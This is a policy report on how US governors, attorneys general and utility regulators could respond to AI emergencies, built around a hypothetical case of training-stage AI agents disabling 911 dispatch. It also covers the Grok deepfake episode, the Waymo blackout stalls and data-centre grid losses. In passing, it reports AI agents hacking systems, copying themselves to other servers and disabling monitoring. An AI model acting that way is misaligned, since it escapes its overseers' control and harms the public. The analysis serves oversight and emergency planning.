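Companies are normally entitled to a hearing before the government stops their business. But the Supreme Court has allowed officials to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal power to stop mining operations that put the public in imminent danger. Under California's proposal, an order would similarly take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Evidence is the harder issue, because a governor might have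 only the developer's logs and a county's description of frozen screens, whereas a mine inspector can see a failing dam.

Developers might also demand compensation under the constitutional rule that government must pay for private property it takes for public use. A state plainly must pay for property it commandeers, but it usually owes nothing for temporarily ordering a company to stop a harmful activity. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, argues similarly that it would merely require "those who cause harm to bear the cost of that harm". A legislature cannot settle the question by declaring that its law takes nothing, but a company would have a weak claim to compensation if the order was short and preserved its model.

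The strength of a free-speech objection depends on what the order stops. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, and disabling a public chatbot would prevent millions of people from using it to write and to find information. An order against agents that are breaking into computers targets conduct, so the state could defend it much more easily. An emergency does not suspend constitutional rights. During the pandemic, for example, the Supreme Court blocked some of California's limits on religious gatherings.

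Shutting down a model without warning can be dangerous, for example by harming patients if a hospital uses it to sort urgent cases. SB 1047 would have made developers consider this risk, and California's new proposal relies on choosing the least restrictive measure. A more specific federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could require a company to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. California could usefully copy that provision, although an earlier version of the model might have the same fault.

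### Can any federal body do it?

The federal government can restrict who may use an AI model, but no federal agency has a power written specifically for stopping a training run. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that the Department of Commerce has used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. President Trump claims that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, NDTV Profit reports.

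The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order AI systems shut down. The secretary could act, for example, if unintended AI conduct had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Defying an emergency order would bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and its sponsor wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

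Even if the bill passed, it might not apply to the test case. The $300 million in losses is three times the bill's threshold, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to outside users, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The agents in the test case are still in training. A state power that covered training would therefore fill a gap, at least until Congress broadened the bill.

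The strongest practical objection is that officials in both Washington and Sacramento may not understand the system well enough to give a useful order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety.

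California has some expertise to build on. *Government Code section 11549.65* requires Cal OES to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. The November report proposes adding licensed testers who would have access to the models and would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. But these testers may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The November report suggests that state officials could assign the testers instead of letting companies choose their own.

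Thierer's objection is a good reason for the state to specify the result and leave the technical steps to the developer. It is less persuasive as a reason to give the state no power at all, because an official who doesn't know how to stop the agents can still see that ambulances are not leaving.

### An order in the test case

The governor could not realistically issue an order before day 2, when the developer discovers that its agents are responsible, because until then the governor would not know whom to order. Even on day 2, the developer might not have to tell California anything, so a shutdown power would be of little use without the faster reporting that the November report also proposes.

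The governor would first declare an emergency covering the affected Californian counties, then address an order to the developer and its chief executive. It could require the company to:

1. Stop the training run and every agent it controls, wherever the servers are.
2. Cancel the passwords and other credentials that the agents have used.
3. Preserve the model's weights and all logs, so that investigators can establish what happened.
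4. Give Cal OES and the software supplier an engineer they can reach at any hour.
5. List every copy of the model that it knows of, and who holds each one.
6. Confirm in writing within six hours what it has stopped and what it has been unable to stop.

The order should expire after a fixed period, perhaps seven days, unless the governor renews it. It should not cover the company's released models unless evidence suggests they are involved. Stopping the agents would not cut off hospitals or federal users, because the agents are still in training.

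Most developers would probably stop before the governor signed an order, if only to limit their liability. An order would matter most if the company wanted to keep the run going while it investigated, or disputed that its agents were responsible. It could also give executives who were willing to stop a clear legal reason to abandon an expensive run.

The developer could comply with the order by remotely halting its own work on the Texas servers. The order would not bind the separate company that owns the data centre, at least if that company had no relevant presence in California. If the developer refused or had lost access, California's governor could ask the governor of Texas to order the data centre's owner to switch off the servers. The two governors' offices could agree on the wording beforehand, since the owner would want to know exactly which machines to switch off and which other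 customers were using them.

Copies held by others are much harder to reach. If the agents had copied themselves onto computers in other states, the developer could help find the copies, but the computers' owners or the authorities there would have to remove them. If the company had published the weights, thousands of people might hold copies, and no single order could recall them. SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. Al Bayan reports that the November report concedes that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable.

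## What state attorneys general can do quickly

A state attorney general can act against an AI company without waiting for the governor to declare an emergency. The office can warn the public within hours and write to the company within a day or two, but it needs a court order to force the company to stop. In January 2026 California's attorney general sent a legal demand to xAI over a surge of sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok. The letter went out 18 days after the surge began and two days after the company announced its main restrictions.

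### Stopping harm and punishing it

Enforcement is a form of emergency response when it stops harm that is still happening. Punishing past harm may deter other companies, but it does not help people who need help now. A single lawsuit can seek to stop ongoing harm and punish past harm.

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach came too late to help stop it, because Hugging Face had already done so itself in July 2026. The state announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to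 Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order might prevent another breach.

### The tools, from fastest to slowest

| Tool | Usual speed | Needs a court? | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Hours | No | None directly |
| Demand letter | A day or two | No | Threat of a lawsuit |
| Civil investigative demand | Days to serve, weeks to answer | Only if the company resists | Must hand over documents or answer questions |
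| Temporary restraining order | One to several days | Yes | Must stop or do something until a fuller hearing |
| Injunction | Weeks for a preliminary one, often years for a permanent one | Yes | Must obey until trial, or indefinitely |
| Settlement | Usually months or years | Usually, to make it enforceable | Must do what it has agreed to |

A civil investigative demand is a subpoena that an attorney general can issue before suing. It secures evidence but doesn't stop anything.

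A temporary restraining order is the fastest way for a state attorney general to have a court halt a company's conduct. In California, the state must normally notify the company by 10 am on the court day before the hearing, though a judge can shorten that in exceptional circumstances. A hearing on a preliminary injunction normally follows within 15 days. If a statute authorises an injunction and the state will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company, an advantage that private plaintiffs don't have.

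Settlements are slow, but they can specify product details that a judge might hesitate to order. For example, Oregon's $125 million settlement with Meta limits children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook and blocks their access overnight, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026).

### The legal basis

Every state has a consumer-protection law against deceptive business practices, and most also prohibit unfair ones. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers any "unlawful" practice, so the attorney general can use it to enforce many other statutes. The state doesn't have to show that a particular customer lost money. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, and the total can be large if a court counts each user or image as a separate violation.

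SB 53's civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek, punish past violations. To stop a developer from violating SB 53, the attorney general could argue that a violation is also an unlawful business practice, which would let a court issue an injunction. No court is known to have ruled on that argument.

### Grok, day by day

The states had early notice. ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform* reports that in August 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked every state attorney general to investigate Grok's "spicy" feature, which could produce nude videos. In December xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, and people began using them to "undress" photographs of women and children, with a surge starting around the New Year. The Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon AG suit against Grok to protect children*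 (2026) cites an estimate of three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

The timeline below counts 29 December as day 1.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 January | Grok limits image editing to paying subscribers |
| 17 | 14 January, morning | California announces an investigation |
| 17 | 14 January, late | X, the social network where Grok posts, announces limits for all users |
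| 19 | 16 January | California sends its demand letter |
| 26 | 23 January | A group of 35 attorneys general demands further action |
| 330 | 23 November | Oregon and Virginia sue |

The California Attorney General's letter demanded that xAI stop creating, or helping others create, sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and stop producing sexual images of anyone who appears to be under 18. It gave the company five days to confirm the steps it was taking, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The state could act quickly because the images were public and the law was specific. A statute on pornographic deepfakes had taken effect about two weeks earlier, and its author had reminded prosecutors that they could use it, according to CalMatters' *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes*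 (2026).

The letter cannot have caused the change of 14 January, because the letter came later. The investigation might have contributed, since Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) is time-stamped 9:50 am in California, some hours before X's announcement. However, according to techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*, the Telegraph had reported the day before that Grok was already refusing such requests. The techyes article is weaker evidence because it appears to be a copy of a report by The Verge.

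Foreign governments had also put more pressure on X by then. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and Britain and the European Union were investigating, according to The Independent's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*. *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (Thubron, 2026) reports that X said it was blocking the images in Britain to comply with a law against creating them. X most likely acted because of the combined pressure, with California affecting the timing at most. X's promise to block such images wherever they were illegal also suggests that specific laws mattered.

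California's letter still had a purpose because the change was incomplete. On the day the state sent it, Reuters found that Grok would still make such images privately, according to Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026). Virginia's lawsuit alleges that X's January statements about its new limits were misleading, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* reports that the company, since renamed, says it tightened its protections promptly.

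### Acting together

Attorneys general often write to companies jointly. One or a few offices draft a letter and circulate it, often through their national association, and others sign if they agree. Choosing leaders from both parties makes it easier to recruit others. For example, two Democrats and two Republicans led the August 2025 letter in which 44 attorneys general warned twelve AI companies about sexual conversations with children (RiverBender, *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States*).

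In May 2025, 28 attorneys general wrote to Meta asking whether it had deliberately removed safeguards from its chatbots, and gave it until 10 June to reply (Alaska Native News' *Attorney General Taylor Joins Coalition Urging Meta* (2025)). In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better testing and citing at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*).

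States in these coalitions make few binding commitments. Signing a letter does not commit a state to sue, and the company does not have to answer. The letter puts pressure on the company because dozens of lawsuits could follow. In a joint investigation, the states usually agree in writing to keep shared evidence confidential, but each decides for itself whether to sue or settle. Oregon and Virginia coordinated their Grok suits but filed them separately under their own statutes.

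On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) says they want safety and transparency built in from the start, state AI laws left in place, and full authority for states to enforce federal rules. That authority could speed up a response, since an attorney general could rely on a rule written for AI instead of having to argue that a general statute applies.

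A standing channel to AI companies would be more useful in an emergency than another letter. In November 2025, a group of attorneys general launched an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft to identify emerging risks and draft safety guidelines, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2025). Emergency response is not among its stated tasks, but the task force could easily keep a list of people to call at each company.

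### Where the tools fall short

The harm must usually fit an existing law. Consumer law works best when a company has misled its customers, but the victims of an escaped AI agent may never have dealt with the developer. California's suit against OpenAI therefore also alleges a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

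Courts disagree about how far that idea extends. A California appeals court applied it to lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it for opioids in 2021 and threw out a $465 million judgment. A company can also argue that a court has no power over it in a state where it has no office or customers. The attorney general can reply that the harm occurred in the state, which is a good argument, but the dispute could outlast the emergency.

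Attorneys general may also lack proof. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, the "true extent" of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. An attorney general can eventually obtain the logs by subpoena, but the company chooses what to disclose voluntarily in the first hours.

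Investigations could make companies volunteer less information. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring. A lawyer at another company might conclude that publishing such findings invites a lawsuit. OpenAI says it will keep sharing information with the attorney general, and it is too early to tell whether the suit has made any company more secretive.

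California's public records exemption keeps incident reports from newspapers, but Cal OES may still pass them to state lawyers. The Legislature could go further and bar the state from using what a developer tells responders during an emergency as evidence for penalties, though the state could still prove the same facts from other sources.

The state could also give credit for prompt disclosure. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes do not qualify. An attorney general could announce a similar policy without new legislation by promising to seek lower penalties from a developer that called responders within hours. The credit should not reduce compensation for victims or prevent an order to stop the harmful conduct.

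### Federal enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, on which many states modelled their own laws. Federal and state offices can investigate the same company at the same time, without waiting for each other. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. An industry-wide inquiry is better suited to finding weaknesses that several companies share than to stopping one attack.

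The FTC can share evidence with states that promise to keep it confidential, so a developer might not have to produce the same logs many times. But states cannot assume that the federal government will support them. The Justice Department has backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that make nude images of real people, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right*.

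### What an attorney general could obtain by day 3

On day 1 of the test case, California's attorney general knows only that dispatch systems have failed, so the office has no one to send a letter to yet. It could still repeat the counties' alternative emergency numbers and warn residents about fraudsters posing as repair staff.

The developer learns on day 2 that its agents are responsible, but it may not have to tell the state. If the developer, the software supplier or the FBI tells the state, the attorney general could send a letter that afternoon demanding much the same steps as a governor's order, starting with a halt to the agents. The attorney general could also subpoena the logs the same day, but they probably wouldn't arrive before the outage ended.

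A restraining order by day 3 is possible but would require luck. The office would have to learn of the developer's role early on day 2, and days 2 and 3 would both have to be court days unless a judge agreed to an emergency hearing. The office would also need a sworn statement from a dispatch manager about the failure and another linking the failure to the agents. Without the second statement, a judge would probably refuse the order.

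Public nuisance would be the best legal ground, since the community plainly shares a right to a working 911 service. The case would be much stronger if the developer continued the training run after day 2, because by then it would know that its agents were in other people's systems. If people defy a court order, a judge can jail them until they comply, whereas people who disobey a governor's order can be fined or jailed only after a criminal conviction.

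A developer willing to stop could agree to the order, and a judge could sign it the same day. The company would avoid a contested hearing, and the state would get enforceable promises. The attorney general could not obtain penalties or money for the counties that quickly, and could not penalise the developer for a missing SB 53 report because none would be due yet.

The attorneys general of the other 11 states would do better to send evidence to California than to seek separate orders. If the developer lost control of the servers, the Texas attorney general could also ask a local court to order the data centre's owner to switch them off.

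## AI failures in power, transport and other state-regulated services

The servers in the test case draw electricity through a grid that Texas regulates, and other states regulate the power and telephone companies that AI agents might damage. A state's public utility commission could therefore be among the first to hear of an AI failure. It also has influence over data centres' electricity supply, but cutting off that supply would rarely be a lawful way to stop a dangerous model, and it might not work, because large data centres have their own generators.

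### Where state authority ends

State commissions regulate the sale of electricity to homes and businesses and the local wires that deliver it. Most also oversee gas, water and telephone companies, and California's commission also licenses driverless taxis. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that FERC has certified, writes reliability standards for the bulk grid (large power plants and high-voltage lines). FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that these standards become mandatory once FERC approves them, and that either FERC or NERC can enforce them.

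Texas is a partial exception. Most of the state has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and the state commission oversees its transmission and wholesale market too. NERC's standards still apply there.

In October 2026, FERC rejected part of a plan by PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to the East Coast. That part would have made large new users secure extra power or risk losing their supply first in an emergency. FERC rejected it because states decide who loses power first, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. A grid operator can still order a utility to shed a certain amount of load. FERC's June orders on large users also left retail service, siting and rates to the states, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

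### One outage, several reports

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The ordinary rules for an outage of that kind work as follows:

| Body | What it hears, and when | What it can order |
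|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Notice from the utility within an hour of a major outage "or other newsworthy event" | Inspections, repairs and fines |
| Cal OES warning centre | The same notice | Nothing from the utility, but it alerts other agencies |
| U.S. Department of Energy | A form, normally within six hours, if more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour | Power plants to run in an emergency |
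| Grid operator | Live data and telephone calls | The utility to cut load or reroute power at once |
| NERC | A report, usually within a day, if the event is serious enough for the bulk grid | Penalties for breaking its standards |

California's rule treats an outage as major when 10 percent of a large utility's customers lose power. The outage from the San Francisco fire affected only about 2 percent of PG&E's customers, so the one-hour notice would have depended on whether the outage counted as "newsworthy".

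These duties depend on the effect of a failure, so a utility has to report even if it does not know the cause. Cal OES can therefore learn of a blackout within an hour, while a developer whose AI agents caused it might have 15 days to report. But an outage notice may list a cyber event or failed equipment without mentioning AI.

### Waymo's cars in the same blackout

The fire also knocked out traffic lights, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 cars stalled. That figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars, since Waymo's whole fleet is just over 2,500 cars across several cities, according to Republic World (2025). People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and first responders did so in at least two of those cases. At least three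 cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Particle News' *Waymo blackout stalls prompt probes, software fixes*, a digest of other outlets' reports, relays the company's claim that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. So many other cars sent requests at once that the replies came late and traffic backed up. A test with only a few cars would probably have missed this problem. Any AI system that falls back on human help could fail in the same way if a single event causes every copy to need help at once.

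Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, so he called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, which Waymo did. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Lurie then asked for "a direct line of communication" in future emergencies. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that service resumed the next day and that Waymo began updating its software to give cars information about power outages.

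Two state agencies license the service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the utilities commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The commission told Reuters it was "looking into specifics", and Particle News reports that both agencies were investigating. Neither is reported to have ordered the cars off the road that weekend.

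The commission had early warning of the risk. In the months before it approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, city officials documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits, 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. This is one of the clearest examples of a state shutting down an AI service, and it was legally simple because Cruise could not run the service without the permits. A frontier developer needs no comparable permit to train a model, so a state cannot stop training in the same way.

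Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has given responders something close to what Lurie wanted. Driverless-car companies must keep an emergency telephone line. Emergency officials can also tell a company to clear an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. If AI developers had a similar duty, a county whose dispatch system had failed could reach the engineers directly.

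### AI inside the utility, and AI as its customer

A utility can use AI to forecast demand, suggest which power plants to run, or search photographs of power lines for damage. A low forecast becomes obvious within hours, when demand exceeds it, but other errors can be hard to notice. If inspection software misses a cracked insulator, nobody may look at the photograph again until the insulator fails in a storm months later. The outage report would then list the insulator as the cause, and the commission would learn of the software's mistake only if it asked for the inspection records.

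It is unclear how many state commissions have rules on AI used inside utilities, or whether any requires a report when such a system fails. Ordinary outage rules apply either way, and a commission can usually demand a utility's records and penalise poor maintenance, whether a person or a program made the mistake. Adding a question to the existing outage form about whether software made or recommended a relevant decision would take little effort.

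California's rules on driverless taxis come closer to requiring companies to report AI failures. The state's utilities commission collects data from the companies every quarter, and a 2024 decision added stoppages in traffic to that data. The data can inform licensing decisions but arrive too late to help responders when a stopped taxi is blocking an ambulance.

A data centre is a utility customer, and it can disturb the grid even when every model inside it works perfectly. The effect depends on how much power it uses and how its electrical equipment reacts to a fault.

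### The Virginia load losses

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, automatic switches at both ends of the line repeatedly tried to restore it, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each time, protective equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, as it should. Nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal during the faults.

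Equipment at some data centres counts such voltage dips and typically moves the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, about 60 data centres dropped about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*.

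A sudden fall in demand is a problem because power plants briefly produce more electricity than is being used, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage. Both stayed below dangerous levels that evening, although operators had to bring the voltage down. The data centres' equipment had protected the computers, as its owners intended. But grid operators had not expected so many sites to react together, and NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies did not predict such losses.

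A loss of similar size followed in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a line failure in Northern Virginia led to a loss of about 3,800 megawatts, the largest PJM has experienced, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). When the first group of data centres disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused a second group to disconnect. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. PJM reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the sites were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early.

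Between September 2025 and November 2026, NERC moved from advice towards binding rules:

- **September 2025:** It recommended practices for connecting large users. The replies showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres.
- **May 2026:** It issued its highest level of alert, described in NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026). The seven actions included better computer models of data centres, instruments to record faults, and direct communication between grid operators and the sites. Companies had to reply by 3 August, but faced no penalty for failing to act.
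- **July 2026:** FERC ordered it to file mandatory standards by the end of the year, six days before the largest loss.
- **November 2026:** It submitted its proposal to FERC, as did PJM, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

NERC's draft standards cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The draft does not yet fix the main problem, which is that sites disconnect when the voltage dips. PJM expects NERC's rules on this in 2027 and has asked FERC to approve PJM's own rules in the meantime, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

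### Texas: SB 6 and the pause on approvals

A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, addresses the opposite problem, large users that stay on the grid when there is too little power. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of households lost electricity while nearby industrial sites kept running. A power company executive told Utility Dive that SB 6 could prevent a repeat. The law applies to users of 75 megawatts or more and provides two ways to reduce their demand.

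In Texas, utilities must be able to cut off large users during "firm load shed", the deliberate blackouts that keep a grid from collapsing. The requirement, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service*, includes installing any necessary equipment before the site connects. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the rule covers non-critical sites that connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. It would not apply to data centres connected earlier.

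**Backup power or curtailment.** Under the text published by the Texas Legislature, ERCOT may act earlier in an emergency, once it has used almost all the reserves it can buy. It may then tell the utility to require a large user either to run its own backup generators or to use less power. ERCOT must set the trigger beforehand and give notice, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas summary.

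On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused data centres that had not yet connected to the grid, telling the state utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre in the queue before any could move forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data centres. Officials knew little about the data centres. When the commission surveyed 377 data-centre companies about water and power, 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

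ERCOT postponed its study of the first batch of projects the same day, which shows that a governor can get quick results from a grid operator. But the audit covered money, electricity, water, neighbours and ownership, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), and not the models the computers would run. The pause also did not apply to sites with their own power or places outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso, according to KERA News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large projects faced possible delays. At least 335 data centres already operating in Texas could keep running.

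Texas regulators resumed environmental permits for data centers in November, after Abbott had also paused those in September, but this did not by itself reopen the queue for grid connections. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT was due to present its findings on 10 December, a week before the commission was to discuss them. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules.

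### Could Texas stop a model by cutting its power?

Suppose the developer in the test case loses control of its Texas servers, and state officials ask ERCOT to have them disconnected.

Officials could argue that the law covers danger from any source. Utility rules commonly allow a company to disconnect a customer without notice when there is a dangerous condition, and servers that are disabling 911 dispatch are dangerous in the ordinary sense of the word. This argument would be strongest if the agents had entered the control systems of power plants, because stopping them would then protect the grid itself. Earlier in 2026, Abbott also asked the commission and ERCOT to find powers they could use to "safeguard Texans, their property, and resources". If the site is new, it already has the switch required by SB 6.

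The developer or the data centre's owner would reply that an agency has only the powers the legislature gave it. SB 6 allows a site to be cut off during an electricity shortage, and an attack on dispatch software in 12 states doesn't cause one. The rules on dangerous conditions cover hazards such as faulty wiring. Disconnection would also cut power to any other customers' computers in the same building.

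The owner's argument is better unless the grid itself is under attack. Even then, agents at a disconnected site could keep working until its fuel ran out. The Virginia data centres kept running on their own power when they left the grid, and SB 6 expressly lets a site switch to backup generators instead of reducing its use. Cutting off a very large site without warning could also cause a disturbance like the one in Virginia.

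It would be sounder for the governor to issue an emergency order to the data centre's owner, who can shut down the servers and leave the generators off. ERCOT should still hear about the order first, so that it can prepare for the drop in demand.

### If the test case spread to power and telephones

Suppose the agents also entered an electric utility and a telephone company in Vermont on day 3. The utility would have to tell the Department of Energy within an hour if the intrusion interrupted its operations. The telephone company would have two hours to notify the Federal Communications Commission of a large outage. Vermont's utility commission could press both companies to restore service and later examine whether they had protected their systems properly. It would have no authority over the developer, which sells no utility service in the state.

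In California, telephone companies must also notify Cal OES within an hour of discovering an outage that prevents at least a set number of people from calling 911 or receiving emergency alerts. If both networks failed there too, Cal OES could learn of the telephone outage and the blackout on day 3. A duty officer who saw both notices and knew of the dispatch failures would have good reason to suspect a common cause and ask the software supplier, without waiting for the developer to report.

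## False emergencies and the 911 system

False calls can cause a 911 centre to fail its callers even when its telephones and software work, because they take up the same call-takers and patrol cars as real ones. Hoaxers have begun to use synthetic voices and AI-made images, though the evidence is uneven. They clearly used AI in some image pranks and plausibly in many hoax calls, but there appears to be no public record of an AI-generated flood of calls blocking an American centre.

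### How a centre handles a call

A county, city or police department usually runs the local 911 centre and pays for it with local taxes and fees on phone bills. A state 911 office typically distributes the fee money and oversees the shared network. Iowa Homeland Security and Emergency Management, the state's emergency management agency, says it does this for 111 centres in 99 counties.

A typical call goes through four steps:

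1. The phone network sends the call to the centre that covers the caller's location, with a callback number and an estimate of where the caller is.
2. A call-taker asks where the emergency is and what is happening, and enters the answers in the dispatch system.
3. A dispatcher, who may be the same person in a small centre, sends police, fire or ambulance crews, often while the caller is still talking.
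4. The call-taker asks for more detail and updates the crews on their way.

Much of the checking therefore happens after the response has begun. This saves time in a real emergency, but it also allows a convincing lie to send armed officers out within a minute or two.

In 2019 the states reported 5,373 911 call centres to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), according to RCR Wireless News. Of these, 4,622 took calls directly, and the rest received transfers. Mergers have probably changed the count since then. The centres handled 215.2 million calls in 2024, according to the County Commissioners Association of Pennsylvania's *911 Calls* (2026).

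Many 911 centres are short of staff. In a 2025 survey covered by Police1, 74 percent of centres had open posts, down from 82 percent a year earlier. Maryland's 9-1-1 Specialist Recruitment and Retention Workgroup (2025) found 14.5 percent of posts vacant at the state's 24 primary centres. Call-takers also handle administrative calls, which made up 60 to 75 percent of all calls in a survey described in Route Fifty's *911 call centers cope with more calls, fewer workers* (2024).

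A single false call can divert emergency crews and lead to a death. In January 2024 a man claimed to have shot his girlfriend at the Washington home of Tanya Chutkan, a federal judge. Police and several fire and rescue teams set out, and eleven minutes passed before a firefighter at the house told dispatchers to recall them, according to CNN's *High-profile political figures are the targets in the latest wave of ‘swatting’* (2024). Nobody was hurt that night, but in 2017 police responding to a hoax call in Kansas shot and killed Andrew Finch at his front door.

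### Swatting, flooding and deceived callers

**Swatting** is a false report of violence meant to bring armed police to a victim's address. The name comes from SWAT teams, the police units that often respond. **Call flooding**, also known as telephony denial of service, ties up a 911 centre's lines so that real callers cannot get through. A false emergency can also arise when someone believes a **fake image, voice or alert** and calls for help in good faith.

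Generative AI could affect each in different ways:

| | Swatting | Call flooding | Deceived callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Already low | Automated dialling was already cheap | A phone app is enough |
| Volume | One hoaxer can make more calls | Many artificial voices can talk at once | One image can reach thousands of people |
| Realism | A natural voice hides the hoaxer's own | Call-takers need longer to recognise each fake | People trust a familiar voice or place |
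| Language | A hoaxer abroad can sound local | Calls in several languages can tie up interpreters | A fake can suit any audience |

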